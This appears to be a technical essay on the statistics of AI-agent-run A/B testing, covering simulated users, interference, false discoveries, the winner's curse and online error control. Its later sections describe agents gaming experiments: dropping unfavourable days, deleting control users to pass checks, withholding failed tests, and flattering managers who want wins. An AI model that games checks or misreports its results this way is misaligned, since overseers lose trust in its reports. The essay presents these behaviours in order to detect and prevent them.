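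Some companies want to run early tests on simulated users instead of real ones, by prompting language models to respond as particular customers would. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one, subject to the same two conditions. They used GPT-4o mini to predict clicks in 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy. The raw predictions captured 39% of the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. After flexible calibration against human data, two methods captured 62% and 68%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But a calibration that works on past changes can still fail on a new kind of change, which is where a simulation would save the most.

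*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compared simulations with 67 real marketing tests. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each modelled on a customer from the real test. The simulations predicted the direction of the measured effect 70% of the time. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the real tests were so noisy that a repeat of the same test would have agreed with the first only 69% of the time. The 70% is therefore not clear evidence that the simulator can distinguish good changes from bad. Its verdicts (launch, harmful or inconclusive) matched the real ones in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

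The simulations also exaggerated the effects. Calibrating them on customers' earlier behaviour reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 tests, but shrinking the predicted effects does not show which version is better.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, report higher accuracy, 75% on 20 tests of clicks and 80% on 20 tests of subscriptions. They had excluded tests with ambiguous results, which makes the task easier. For clicks, agents reached 75% when they saw both versions together and rated each from 1 to 10, but only 40% to 45% with three other question formats. Benomar and colleagues compared the formats on the same 40 tests they used to measure accuracy, so the best result is probably somewhat optimistic.

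In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested the kind of predictions his company, Squoosh, sells. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged screenshots from 330 real tests. Its agreement with the recorded winners was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For tests with significant results it was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Always choosing the new version would be right about 75% to 85% of the time on such collections, because the new version won most of the tests in them. In a further check, the model's unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests they shared, but agreement with the real winners was −0.10, measured on only 33 tests. Consistency among simulated users' answers is therefore not evidence that the answers are right.

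Newer models may do better, although Dooskin found no gain from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even an accurate simulator might be of little use for studying novelty effects. Hut and Masoero's simulator has no memory between queries, so every simulated customer sees the change for the first time. Persson and colleagues note that predicting long-term effects this way relies on two surrogates in a row, because simulated behaviour stands in for real short-term behaviour, which then stands in for long-term outcomes.

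### Measuring what lasts

The cheapest check splits each customer's time since first exposure into two halves and calculates

(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T and C are the average outcomes in the treatment and control groups in each half. If the change has raised a metric, a clearly negative value means the lift is fading. Comparing the same customers in both halves avoids the problem of only frequent customers reaching a tenth day. Sadeghi and colleagues detected the fading clicks on msn.com this way (p = 0.0083). The check needs no extra traffic, but it cannot separate learning from seasonality, and a slow decline may not show up in two weeks.

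Staggered exposure does separate them. The shop gives guest checkout to one random group in week one and to another in week four, then compares the two groups in week four. Both use the same version in the same week, so any difference beyond chance comes from the first group's longer experience. Google refined this design by assigning a new random set of browsers to the change each day and comparing them with browsers that had it throughout. The method divides users among more groups, which reduces statistical power, and experimenters must still wait for users to learn.

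Some companies instead discard the first few days of data. That removes the effect of brief curiosity, but if the shop dropped the first week of its two-week test, the fading change would still show a lift of 2%. *When Both Sides Adapt* warns that discarding an early period can amplify the effects of adaptation, depending on the aim of the experiment.

A holdback group is a small random share of users who do not receive a set of launched changes, often for months. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook use one to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments, so it is the most direct check on the total gain an agent has recorded. A true gain of 34% would raise the shop's conversion rate from 5.0% to 6.7%, and about 1,400 held-back visitors would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the shop held back 5% of its 4,600 daily visitors,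 reaching that number would take about six days, counted from when the novelty of the last change had worn off.

The holdback group would not show which of the ten changes had failed. Detecting a single lasting lift of 1% would take about 1.6 million held-back visitors. A holdback also keeps real improvements from some customers and requires engineers to maintain the old version.

A company whose agent runs 100 experiments a week cannot follow each one for three months. Sigerson and colleagues argue that even a few long experiments are valuable, because without them a company cannot check whether its short-term measure predicts the long-term one. The shop could follow a sample of the agent's launches for three months and multiply the recorded gains by the average share that remains. It should choose the sample at random, because teams usually end tests with very large effects early, so the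 tests that run long are not typical.

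## Interference between groups and faulty assignment

The calculations so far assume that one customer's behaviour does not depend on which version other customers get. Interference is a violation of this assumption. A company wants to know the difference between giving a change to everyone and giving it to nobody, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect. A test compares two groups that use the product at the same time. If the groups affect each other, the difference between them is not the same as the global treatment effect.

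### Gains taken from the control group

Suppose a hotel site has 100 rooms for a festival weekend and enough demand to fill them all. Two equal groups of visitors would book 50 rooms each. The site gives one group a faster booking page.

| | Treatment group | Control group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the faster page | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Test | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everybody has the faster page | 50 | 50 | 100 |

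The test shows 50% more bookings in the treatment group, but a full launch does not increase bookings. Repeating the test at a thousand hotels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. With 200 rooms, the control group could still book its 50, and the comparison would be fair.

An agent that keeps whatever scores best will tend to select such changes. It would rank the faster page above a redesign that really raised bookings by 5%, even if it reported both tests accurately. The holdback group recommended earlier for novelty effects would not reveal this error either, because visitors without the faster page would still lose rooms to everyone else, and the launched page would still look 50% better.

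Advertising budgets have the same effect. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes an advertiser with $100 who pays $20 each time someone sees its ad. If the advertiser already spends the full $100, a better method of choosing viewers cannot raise its spending. In a test, however, the advertiser spends more of the $100 on the treatment group, so the new method appears to raise revenue.

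Social ties usually cause the opposite error. If a video app gives half its users a better sharing button, their friends in the control group also receive more videos. Both groups watch more, so the difference between them understates the benefit.

### How much interference Airbnb found

Airbnb measured interference by running two kinds of test at once. For six days in March 2019, it charged higher fees on some of 2.6 million listings. It assigned fees to individual listings in one part of the experiment and to clusters of similar listings in the other, so that close competitors in the second part mostly had the same fees. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* that the higher fees reduced bookings per listing by 0.345 in the first part and 0.277 in the second. Airbnb multiplied these figures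 by an undisclosed constant, so only their ratio is informative.

About 20% of the first estimate was therefore interference, give or take 9 percentage points. When a higher fee made a listing more expensive, some guests booked a cheaper one in the control group instead, which lowered bookings in the treatment group and raised them in the control group. If every listing had carried the higher fee, those guests would have had fewer cheap alternatives. An agent that set fees using the first estimate would overestimate how sensitive guests are to price.

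The 20% estimate is a lower limit, because some competing listings were in different clusters. It also depends on how the data are analyzed. The 2020 version of the paper, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, put the share at 32.60%. That version also describes a second experiment, on price suggestions to hosts, where the estimated share was 54.16% but not statistically significant. The evidence that interference occurred is stronger than the evidence about its size.

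### Recommenders that learn from each other

Two recommendation algorithms in an A/B test can interfere with each other even if their users never compete for anything. Companies often retrain both algorithms on the combined data from the two groups, so each learns from what the other showed its users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

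A simplified version of their model shows how it arises. Let b be an algorithm's own quality and g the value of the data it generates, with 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control. In the test, both versions learn from an equal mixture of data, worth (g₀ + g₁) ÷ 2, so this term cancels:

measured effect = b₁ − b₀

effect of a full launch = (b₁ + g₁) − (b₀ + g₀)

Suppose the new version shows more unfamiliar videos. This lowers viewing by 1% at first, but the resulting data about people's tastes raise it by 3%. A full launch would therefore raise viewing by 2%. The test shows a 1% loss because the control group benefits equally from the new data, so an agent would reject the change. It would also overrate an algorithm that shows few unfamiliar videos and relies on data from the other group.

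Brennan and colleagues found signs of interference in a test on a recommender with millions of users. The treatment promoted recently published content in some countries. Among the control countries, viewers watched more of the new content where they shared more interests with viewers in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation, which comes from a before-and-after comparison, is not rigorous proof.

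Training each version only on its own group's data removes only half the error in the simple model, because each version has half as much data as it would after a full launch. Having less data may also hurt one algorithm more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record by how likely each version was to produce it. Brennan and colleagues point out that those probabilities may be hard to estimate.

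In *BAFF* (2026), Oh, Youn and colleagues compared such options in live advertising auctions. They first gave a new model all the traffic for two days to get a reference version free of the old model's data. Later they ran the reference alongside versions trained in other ways, each with 20% of the traffic.

| Training data | Cost per click | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, own data only | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
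| Both models' data | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Own half of the data | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Own half, plus the old model's records where the new model would have bid at least as much | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |

A company could have mistaken the halved cost in the second row for a large improvement. Splitting the data did little better than sharing it, while the filter came close to the reference. But the comparison covered one advertiser for three days, the intervals overlap, and the reference had learned from data from different days, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

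### Designs that separate the groups, and their cost

Cluster randomisation, as in Airbnb's second group of listings, assigns units that affect each other together. Airbnb grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search. The cost is precision, because listings in a cluster have similar results and each one adds less information. If a cluster has m members whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

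1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Airbnb's clusters averaged 328 listings, so a correlation of only 0.005 between listings in the same cluster would multiply the variance by 2.6. The actual increase was about that large. The clustered part of the experiment had three times as many listings as the other part, yet its standard error was nearly the same (0.012 compared with 0.013).

A switchback test gives everyone the same version at any one time and alternates between versions. If the hotel site sold rooms only for the same night, it could use the faster page on randomly chosen days and compare total bookings. All 100 rooms would sell under either version, so the test would correctly show no effect.

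Switchbacks are prone to carryover, where one period affects the next. If the site sells rooms for a future festival, fast bookings on Monday leave fewer rooms to sell on Tuesday. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that compares sending the nearest driver with a method that keeps drivers well placed for later requests. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver method benefits from the good positions the other method left. Hu and Wager prove that when carryover fades exponentially, a standard switchback must run eight times as long to halve its error, compared with four times as long without carryover. Discarding the data just after each switch brings the factor close to four again, but the company has to know roughly how long the carryover lasts.

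Even without carryover, precision depends on the number of assignments, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains. A two-week test that switches daily has 14 assignments, however many visitors the site has. This matters for agents that accumulate small gains, such as AgentX's average of 0.07% in app time. Even if total app time varied by only 1% from day to day, a switchback across the whole app would need about 6,400 days to detect that gain reliably. Shorter periods give more assignments but also more carryover. The design in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) raises power by switching many items separately in a balanced pattern, but this brings back interference if the items compete.

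The budget-split design of Liu and colleagues at LinkedIn divides each advertiser's budget between the groups. With $50 reserved for each group, neither can take money from the other, and the experiment correctly shows no gain in spending from the better matching method. The company can still assign people individually, so the design is much more precise than assigning whole clusters or alternating days. Liu and colleagues report up to 30 times the statistical power of alternative designs.

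They assume that budgets are continuous, which becomes less realistic as the shares get smaller. If an agent ran 12 such tests at once, each with two groups and its own share of the money, the advertiser with $100 would have $4.17 per group, less than the $20 price of one view. The hotel could reserve 50 rooms for each group, but it might then turn away a customer while a room reserved for the other group stayed empty.

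### Sample ratio mismatch

A test can also fail because the software assigns or records users incorrectly. This can show up as a sample ratio mismatch, where the split between groups differs from the planned one by more than chance would likely produce.

Suppose the shoe shop plans an equal split and records 32,000 visitors in the control group and 31,000 in the treatment group. With 63,000 visitors in total, it expected 31,500 in each. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

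χ² = (32,000 − 31,500)² ÷ 31,500 + (31,000 − 31,500)² ÷ 31,500 = 15.9

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 times in 100,000, so the shop should look for a fault before it reads any other result. Perhaps the new page loads slowly on old phones, and 1,000 visitors leave before the software records them. If guest checkout has no effect and none of those visitors would have bought anything, each group makes 1,600 purchases. The conversion rates are then 5.00% and 5.16%, a false relative gain of 3.2%. With this fault, about 15% of changes that have no effect would pass as improvements at this sample size, instead of 2.5%. With ten times as many visitors, more than 80% would pass.

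The check needs a strict threshold if an agent runs many tests. With 100 tests a week, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about five false alarms a week, while 0.001 would produce about one every ten weeks.

An agent checking group sizes must also count the units that the software assigned. Airbnb assigned clusters of listings, which varied in size, and planned to place 25% of the clusters in the part of the experiment that assigned listings separately. It placed 1,987 of 7,947 clusters there, which is as close to 25% as possible. Those clusters contained 24.87% of the listings, and a chi-squared test on listings would give a p-value of about 0.000002, so an agent that relied on that test would have rejected a sound experiment.

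An agent can cause a mismatch itself by filtering the data. If it analyses only visitors who opened an account, guest checkout changes who enters the analysis, and the groups are no longer comparable. An agent told to make the check pass could delete 1,000 control visitors at random. The counts would then match, but one group would still be missing the owners of old phones. The shop should therefore run the check on both the original assignment records and the data the agent analysed.

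### Collisions between tests

Companies often let the same user be in several tests at once. If the assignments are independent, each test still correctly measures the average effect of its change across the versions in the other tests. That average can mislead when one change alters the effect of another.

Suppose a button has black text on a red background. One agent tests white text while another tests a white background. Either change alone raises conversion from 5.0% to 5.4%, but together they make the text invisible, and conversion falls to 4.6%. If each test splits users equally, average conversion is 5.0% with white text and 5.2% without it. The same is true of the white background, so both changes look harmful and the agents reject both, even though adopting either one alone would raise conversion.

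The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of tests. *AgentX* reports that concurrent experiments rose from 15 to 60 over the three weeks, so the number of pairs rose from 105 to 1,770. An engineer with one or two tests can ask colleagues what else is running, but nobody can check 1,770 pairs that way.

AgentX places its experiments in mutually exclusive traffic buckets, fixed shares of users that serve one test at a time. It assigns people by user ID, or by device ID for changes tied to a device. Before each launch, an agent scans all experiment groups for settings that differ from their defaults, because these could create undeclared differences between groups. The agent must not place a test in an occupied bucket or rely on an earlier scan.

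Exclusive buckets prevent the invisible text during the tests, but they reduce precision. If 60 tests split all users equally, each would have a standard error almost eight times that of a test on everyone. Users in different buckets can still compete for the same goods or supply training data to the same model. No user sees two separately tested changes together until the company launches both, so the company should test the combination before a full release.

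### Choosing groups by their past behaviour

When several buckets of users are free, AgentX compares their past behaviour and picks the ones that differ least. This helps if the buckets are small or if earlier tests have changed some users' habits. Two groups that used the app equally last month will probably differ less next month than two picked without this comparison.

The choice becomes a loophole if the agent also decides which group gets the change. Suppose users in two buckets averaged 60 minutes a day last month, but use rose from 58 to 62 minutes in one bucket and fell from 62 to 58 in the other. The averages match, so the buckets pass the balance check. If the agent gives the change to the rising bucket and the trends continue, a useless change will look successful. An agent that learns from its results could come to favour such buckets without intending to cheat.

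Tossing a coin after the matching to decide which group gets the change would prevent this. The trend would then help the change as often as it hurt it, adding noise but no bias. The description of AgentX's traffic assignment includes no such step. The company should also fix the measure of balance in advance, or the agent can choose whichever measure makes a favourable pair look equal.

### Why a language model should not do the assigning

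An agent asked to put half the users in each group at random may assign them by visible identifiers instead. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested six models and found that their choices often followed such identifiers. Some models treated an identifier as a number and acted if it fell in the lowest part of the possible range.

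In one experiment, agents in groups of four each chose whether to take part, without communicating, and had to get the share taking part as close as possible to a third. When all four saw the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups. If the agents had chosen independently at the same rates, 19% and 22% of groups would have been unanimous. When identifiers began with the current time, which gives them low numerical values, more than 90% of agents took part. Telling agents to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity under a shared identifier to 61% and 69%.

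A correct overall rate can hide nonrandom selection. Ezaki and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to select about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. It selected 17 of 1,008, which looks reasonable, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the range.

In an A/B test, a similar rule could put customers with low account numbers in one group. If the shop numbers accounts in order, these are its oldest customers, who may buy more with any checkout. The groups could be equal in size, so a chi-squared test would not detect the problem. Ezaki and colleagues did not study A/B assignment, and the rule was weaker when the target was one half, so the size of the risk is unknown. But ordinary software can assign users reliably, so there is no reason to take the risk. When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models tested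 followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

Testing software usually assigns users to groups by combining each user's ID with a value specific to the experiment and hashing the result into a number that looks random. Each user then sees the same version on every visit, and the groups in one test are unrelated to those in another. A random number generator should choose the experiment's value once, and the agent should not be able to redraw it. If an agent could try 20 values and keep the split in which the treatment group had spent most in the past, about 13% of useless changes would pass as improvements. That figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between past and future spending and an analysis that does not adjust for past spending.

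## When each experiment's result sets the next

Even if a company assigns users correctly, fixes its metric in advance and analyses each test once, some of its results will be false. A false result in a one-off test leads to one bad decision, but an agent that stores its results and draws on them for new ideas can base many later tests on a false one.

### How many declared effects are false

Suppose the shoe shop's agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they also give positive results for 45 of the 900 ideas that don't work. Of the 125 positive results, 45, or 36%, are false. This share is the false discovery rate, and it depends on how many of the ideas work as well as on the test's power and false-positive rate.

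| Ideas that work | False-positive rate | Real effects found | False effects declared | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 69% |

The last row corresponds to an organisation that checks each test about ten times without correction. All three rows count errors in both directions. Half of the false effects look like harm, so in the first row 22.5 of the 102.5 declared improvements, or 22%, are false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the same 22% for the median organisation, where about 10% of ideas succeed.

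An agent that generates ideas with little human effort could move a company from the first row towards the second, because people would no longer have to choose which few ideas are worth an engineer's time.

### False results as premises

Lindon's main concern about long series of tests is that false discoveries will steer an agent towards hypotheses based on noise. Agents already influence which tests come next. According to Optimizely's *The agentic AI experimentation report*, 19.54% of experiments are follow-ups driven by agents' recommendations.

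The harm depends on what share of the stored effects are false. Suppose follow-ups to a real effect work 20% of the time and follow-ups to a false one 2% of the time. If 36% of the stored effects are false, 13.5% of follow-ups work, compared with 10% of fresh ideas, and the share of false effects falls to 29% in the second round. But if careless stopping has made 69% of the stored effects false, only 7.5% of follow-ups work, and the share of false effects rises to 75%.

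A rule in Kuaishou's A/B Agent could make such errors persist. The system rejects any strategy that contradicts historical evidence, no matter how well it scores otherwise. If that evidence is a false positive, the rule could block the experiment that would have exposed it.

The rise in A/B Agent's estimated gain in merchandise value, from 1.1% to 4.8% over five rounds, may also be partly noise. If the published ranges are 95% intervals from independent tests, the results are compatible with all five strategies having the same effect, about 3.2%. If so, chance would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. The steady rise is better evidence of progress, but a test for a linear trend still gives a p-value of 0.12. The agent may therefore have stored lessons about modifications that made no difference.

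False negatives also enter the record. With 80% power, 20 of the 100 good ideas look like failures, and an agent that avoids past failures may never try them again.

### The winner's curse

Even when a winning change really works, its measured effect is usually larger than its true effect. This is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines one of three versions of it as the gap between the estimate for the selected treatment and that treatment's true mean.

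Suppose a change raises conversion by 0.2 percentage points. With 32,000 visitors per group, the shop needs a measured lift of about 0.34 points to reach significance, so the result can be significant only when chance exaggerates the effect. This happens in about 21% of tests, and the average measured lift in those tests is 0.44 points, more than twice the true value. If the true lift is 0.5 points, about 81% of tests reach significance and their average measured lift is 0.56 points, a much smaller exaggeration.

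The errors accumulate when a company adds up the measured gains from its winning experiments. Suppose the agent tests 100 ideas, of which 10 raise conversion by 0.2 percentage points and 90 have no effect.

| Ideas | Winners, on average | Measured lift per winner | True lift per winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that work | 2.1 | 0.44 points | 0.2 points |
| 90 that do nothing | 2.25 | 0.40 points | 0 |

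The shop would record a total gain of about 1.8 points, but the true gain would be 0.4. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, warns that such totals can distort how a company divides resources among its product groups. They could also favour an agent over engineers if the agent finds smaller effects, because tests of the same size overstate smaller effects by a larger proportion.

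*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of design changes that had appeared to bring improvements in earlier tests. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Some of the changes may work better under other conditions, but Kohavi and colleagues think it more likely that many of the original tests had less than 50% power.

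### Repeating the winners

A repeat on new visitors corrects the estimate because the luck that made a change win the first test does not carry over to the second. The shop has to count the repeat result for every winner, even those that miss significance the second time, because counting only the significant repeats would select for luck again.

Repeats also remove most false effects. Suppose the shop repeats all 125 significant tests from the first example. About 64 of the 80 real effects will be significant again, but only about one of the 45 false ones will be, in the same direction as before. The false share falls from 36% to less than 2%. The repeats add 12.5% to the number of tests, and the shop loses the roughly 16 real effects that aren't significant the second time. If the false-positive rate was 20% the first time, a repeat that the shop analyses only once reduces the false share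 from 69% to about 7%.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, but the expense depends on the size of the effects. Repeating one test in eight is practical if the original sample was adequate. However, detecting a lift of 0.2 points with 80% power takes about 190,000 visitors per group, six times the shop's usual number.

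The alternative is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what past experiments suggest is normal. If the true effects of past changes average zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the new estimate has a standard error of s, the shop multiplies the estimate by

σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

With σ at 0.1 points and s at 0.17, the multiplier is about 0.26, so a measured lift of 0.44 becomes 0.11. The Amazon paper proves that this kind of correction removes the bias from the total, even after selection, if the assumed distribution of true effects is right. That condition is hard to meet for an agent whose ideas may be weaker than the engineers' ideas in the archive. If the archive contains mostly winners, past effects will also look too large and the correction will be too small.

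A/B Agent does something similar, multiplying each measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. This should limit the influence of noisy results, but how well it works depends on how the weights are set.

### A budget for false discoveries

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure described earlier controls the false discovery rate, but it needs all the p-values at once. An agent has to decide after each test, without knowing how many will follow. One option is to divide a 5% error budget among all future tests, but the thresholds then shrink towards zero until almost no effect can pass, a problem known as "alpha-death". *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) explains that newer methods avoid this by restoring part of the budget after each discovery.

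Foster and Stine introduced the first such method, alpha-investing, in 2008. The shop starts with a budget, called wealth. If it tests an idea at threshold α and finds no effect, its wealth falls by α ÷ (1 − α). If it declares an effect, its wealth rises by a fixed reward. Here the starting wealth and the reward are both 0.025, and the shop sets each α so that finding no effect would halve its current wealth.

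| Test | Wealth before | Threshold | p-value | Declared effect? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0123 | 0.30 | No | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0062 | 0.02 | No | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0031 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 0.0313 | 0.0154 | 0.012 | Yes | 0.0563 |

*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves that rules of this kind keep the false discovery rate at or below the sum of the starting wealth and the reward, here 5%. The proof assumes that the p-values of useless changes are independent of each other and of all the other p-values, and that an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold.

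Their own rule, LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), spreads the starting wealth W₀ and each later reward over future tests according to a fixed schedule of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which add up to 1. In one version, the threshold for test t is

αₜ = γₜ × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

where α is the target rate. The shares get smaller over time, so the threshold is highest just after a discovery. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives an example with a 5% target and discoveries at tests 1 and 3. The five thresholds are 0.00027, 0.00247, 0.00057, 0.00290 and 0.00093. The second test has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails here.

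Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 tests in which 10% of the hypotheses were true. A fixed threshold of 0.05 found about 128 real effects and 90 false ones, so 41% of declared effects were false. LORD reduced this to 1.1%, but power fell from 64% to 29%, and it found about 58 real effects and fewer than one false one. If the company instead kept the fixed threshold and repeated all 218 winners with the same power and threshold, it would keep about 82 real effects and four or five false ones. Repeating the winners therefore finds more real effects than LORD but needs extra traffic.

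LORD does not remove the winner's curse either. When the change that truly adds 0.2 points passes a threshold of 0.0025, its estimated gain averages about 0.6 points, compared with 0.44 at the usual threshold. A company that uses LORD still needs repeats or shrinkage to estimate its total gain.

### Order and missing failures

These methods assume that the agent fixes each test's place in the sequence before seeing its result. In Sargsyan's example, a p-value of 0.002 would pass as the second test but fail as the third. An agent that held back finished results and submitted them just after a discovery could therefore get weak results accepted. The agent can still use earlier results to choose its next idea, provided it tests that idea on new data.

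The record also has to be complete. If the agent left the first two tests out of the alpha-investing table, it would judge the third at a threshold of 0.0123 instead of 0.0031. If it left out every failure, its wealth could only grow. Over 100 useless ideas, it would then declare about two false effects on average, whereas the full record limits the chance of even one to 5%. An agent might omit tests without intending to distort the record, by deleting ones that crashed or dropping losing ones that it stopped early because they seemed uninformative.

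*STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) therefore encrypts the data so that nobody can see a test result without adding it to a permanent public log. Sargsyan's software similarly prevents anyone from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget. Neither approach helps if the p-values are wrong. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, a flawed test gave three of five changes p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass LORD. A valid test on separate data gave the same three changes p-values of 0.125 or more.

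### Tests that share users

A/B tests often overlap in time or share users, so their results may not be independent. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, solve this with a rule called e-LOND, which uses the e-values introduced earlier for anytime-valid tests. If D is the number of discoveries before test t, the threshold is

αₜ = α × γₜ × (D + 1)

and the shop declares an effect if the e-value is at least 1/αₜ. With a 5% target and equal shares for 100 tests, the first discovery needs an e-value of 2,000 and the tenth needs 200, compared with 20 for a test on its own.

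To prove this, suppose there are R discoveries in total. Each false one contributes 1 ÷ R to the false share, and since R is at least D + 1, its contribution is at most 1 ÷ (D + 1). A declared effect has an e-value e with αₜ × e ≥ 1, so its contribution is also at most αₜ × e ÷ (D + 1), which equals α × γₜ × e. For a useless change, e averages at most 1, so the expected contribution is at most α × γₜ. These bounds add up to at most α over all tests. No step requires the tests to be independent.

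*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies such methods to an experiment that never ends, motivated by how quickly generative AI produces treatments. The experimenter can add or remove a treatment at any time, for any reason based on past data. This suits an agent that starts new tests before the old ones finish. Whenever the set of treatments changes, the system assigns users afresh, because a comparison with control users from an earlier month could reflect changes over time. The method still assumes that users are independent draws from one population, so it does not correct for interference between them.

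### What a high win rate can show

EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes a former e-commerce chief executive whose agent system won all seven of its tests, compared with a typical win rate of about 30%. Drew Marconi, who praised the result, is chief executive of Intelligems, which sells testing software to online shops and benefits if its customers' results look impressive.

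At a win rate of 30%, the chance of seven wins in a row is about 1 in 4,600, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if this user had been chosen in advance. But Marconi singled the user out as "the all-time leader in win rate". Among 1,000 users with seven tests each, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one had a perfect record. Even if all seven ideas worked, tests with 80% power would detect all of them only 21% of the time. The record could reflect unusually large effects or a lenient definition of a win. If a win just means finishing ahead of the control, one in 128 users with seven useless ideas would have a perfect record.

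Optimizely, which sells the agents it evaluates, reports that teams using them throughout the process created 78.66% more experiments and had a 9.26% higher win rate. It describes these teams as "running 78% more experiments", but they concluded only 2.38% more. The number concluded per experiment created was therefore 43% lower, perhaps partly because newer tests were still running. The comparison was also not randomised, so teams that adopt agents this fully may differ from others in skill or budget.

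A higher win rate does not necessarily mean better ideas. If 10% of ideas work, a company that checks each test once has a win rate of about 10.3%. A second uncorrected check would raise it to at least 11.7%, a relative increase of 14%, only because more useless changes would pass. Optimizely uses sequential tests, so peeking may not explain its figures, but the win rate alone cannot rule it out. A company could find out by rerunning a random sample of its agent's winning tests and another of its engineers' on new users, then comparing how much of the original lift remains in each group.

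## Honest error, flattery and deliberate gaming

A company has to know why an agent reports false wins before it can fix the agent. The cause may be incompetence, or sycophancy, which means flattering a user who wants a win. The agent may also search without a plan until it finds a clear result, or game the experiment by deliberately exploiting a measure of success it knows about.

### One dropped day, four causes

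Suppose guest checkout has no effect, and the planned two-week analysis finds no significant difference. Day nine happened to be a bad day for the new version, although nothing went wrong with the data. The agent drops day nine and reports a significant improvement. It could have done so for any of these reasons:

- **Incompetence:** it misreads the time zone in the server log and concludes that day nine is incomplete.
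- **Flattery:** it has read a message from the manager, who hopes to announce a win.
- **Unplanned search:** it tries several reasonable ways of cleaning the data and settles on the one with the clearest result.
- **Gaming:** it knows that the company counts its significant improvements, and it wants one more.

The report would look the same each time. To find the cause, the shop can rerun the agent with one thing changed.

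| Change to the task | Incompetence | Flattery | Unplanned search | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day nine favours the new version | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The manager hopes the new version fails | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The company scores correct verdicts, not wins | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |

Real agents won't behave this neatly, because the causes can combine and the agents' answers vary from run to run. The shop therefore needs many runs of each version. The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues resembles the first row, because it shows that an agent's choice depends on the result but doesn't explain why.

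Evidence about the direction of past errors is easier to gather. Random mistakes should favour the old version as often as the new one. By chance, 32 or more of an agent's 40 mistakes would favour the new version only about once in 11,000 cases. But such a split would not rule out a systematic fault, such as code that always loses some of the control group's purchases.

Evidence that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, or tried to hide it, suggests gaming. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's boundaries and what it did to avoid detection. An agent that calls an exclusion unjustified in its log and then omits that exclusion from its report has not simply made a mistake. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which leading models recognised that they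 were violating a constraint and continued anyway.

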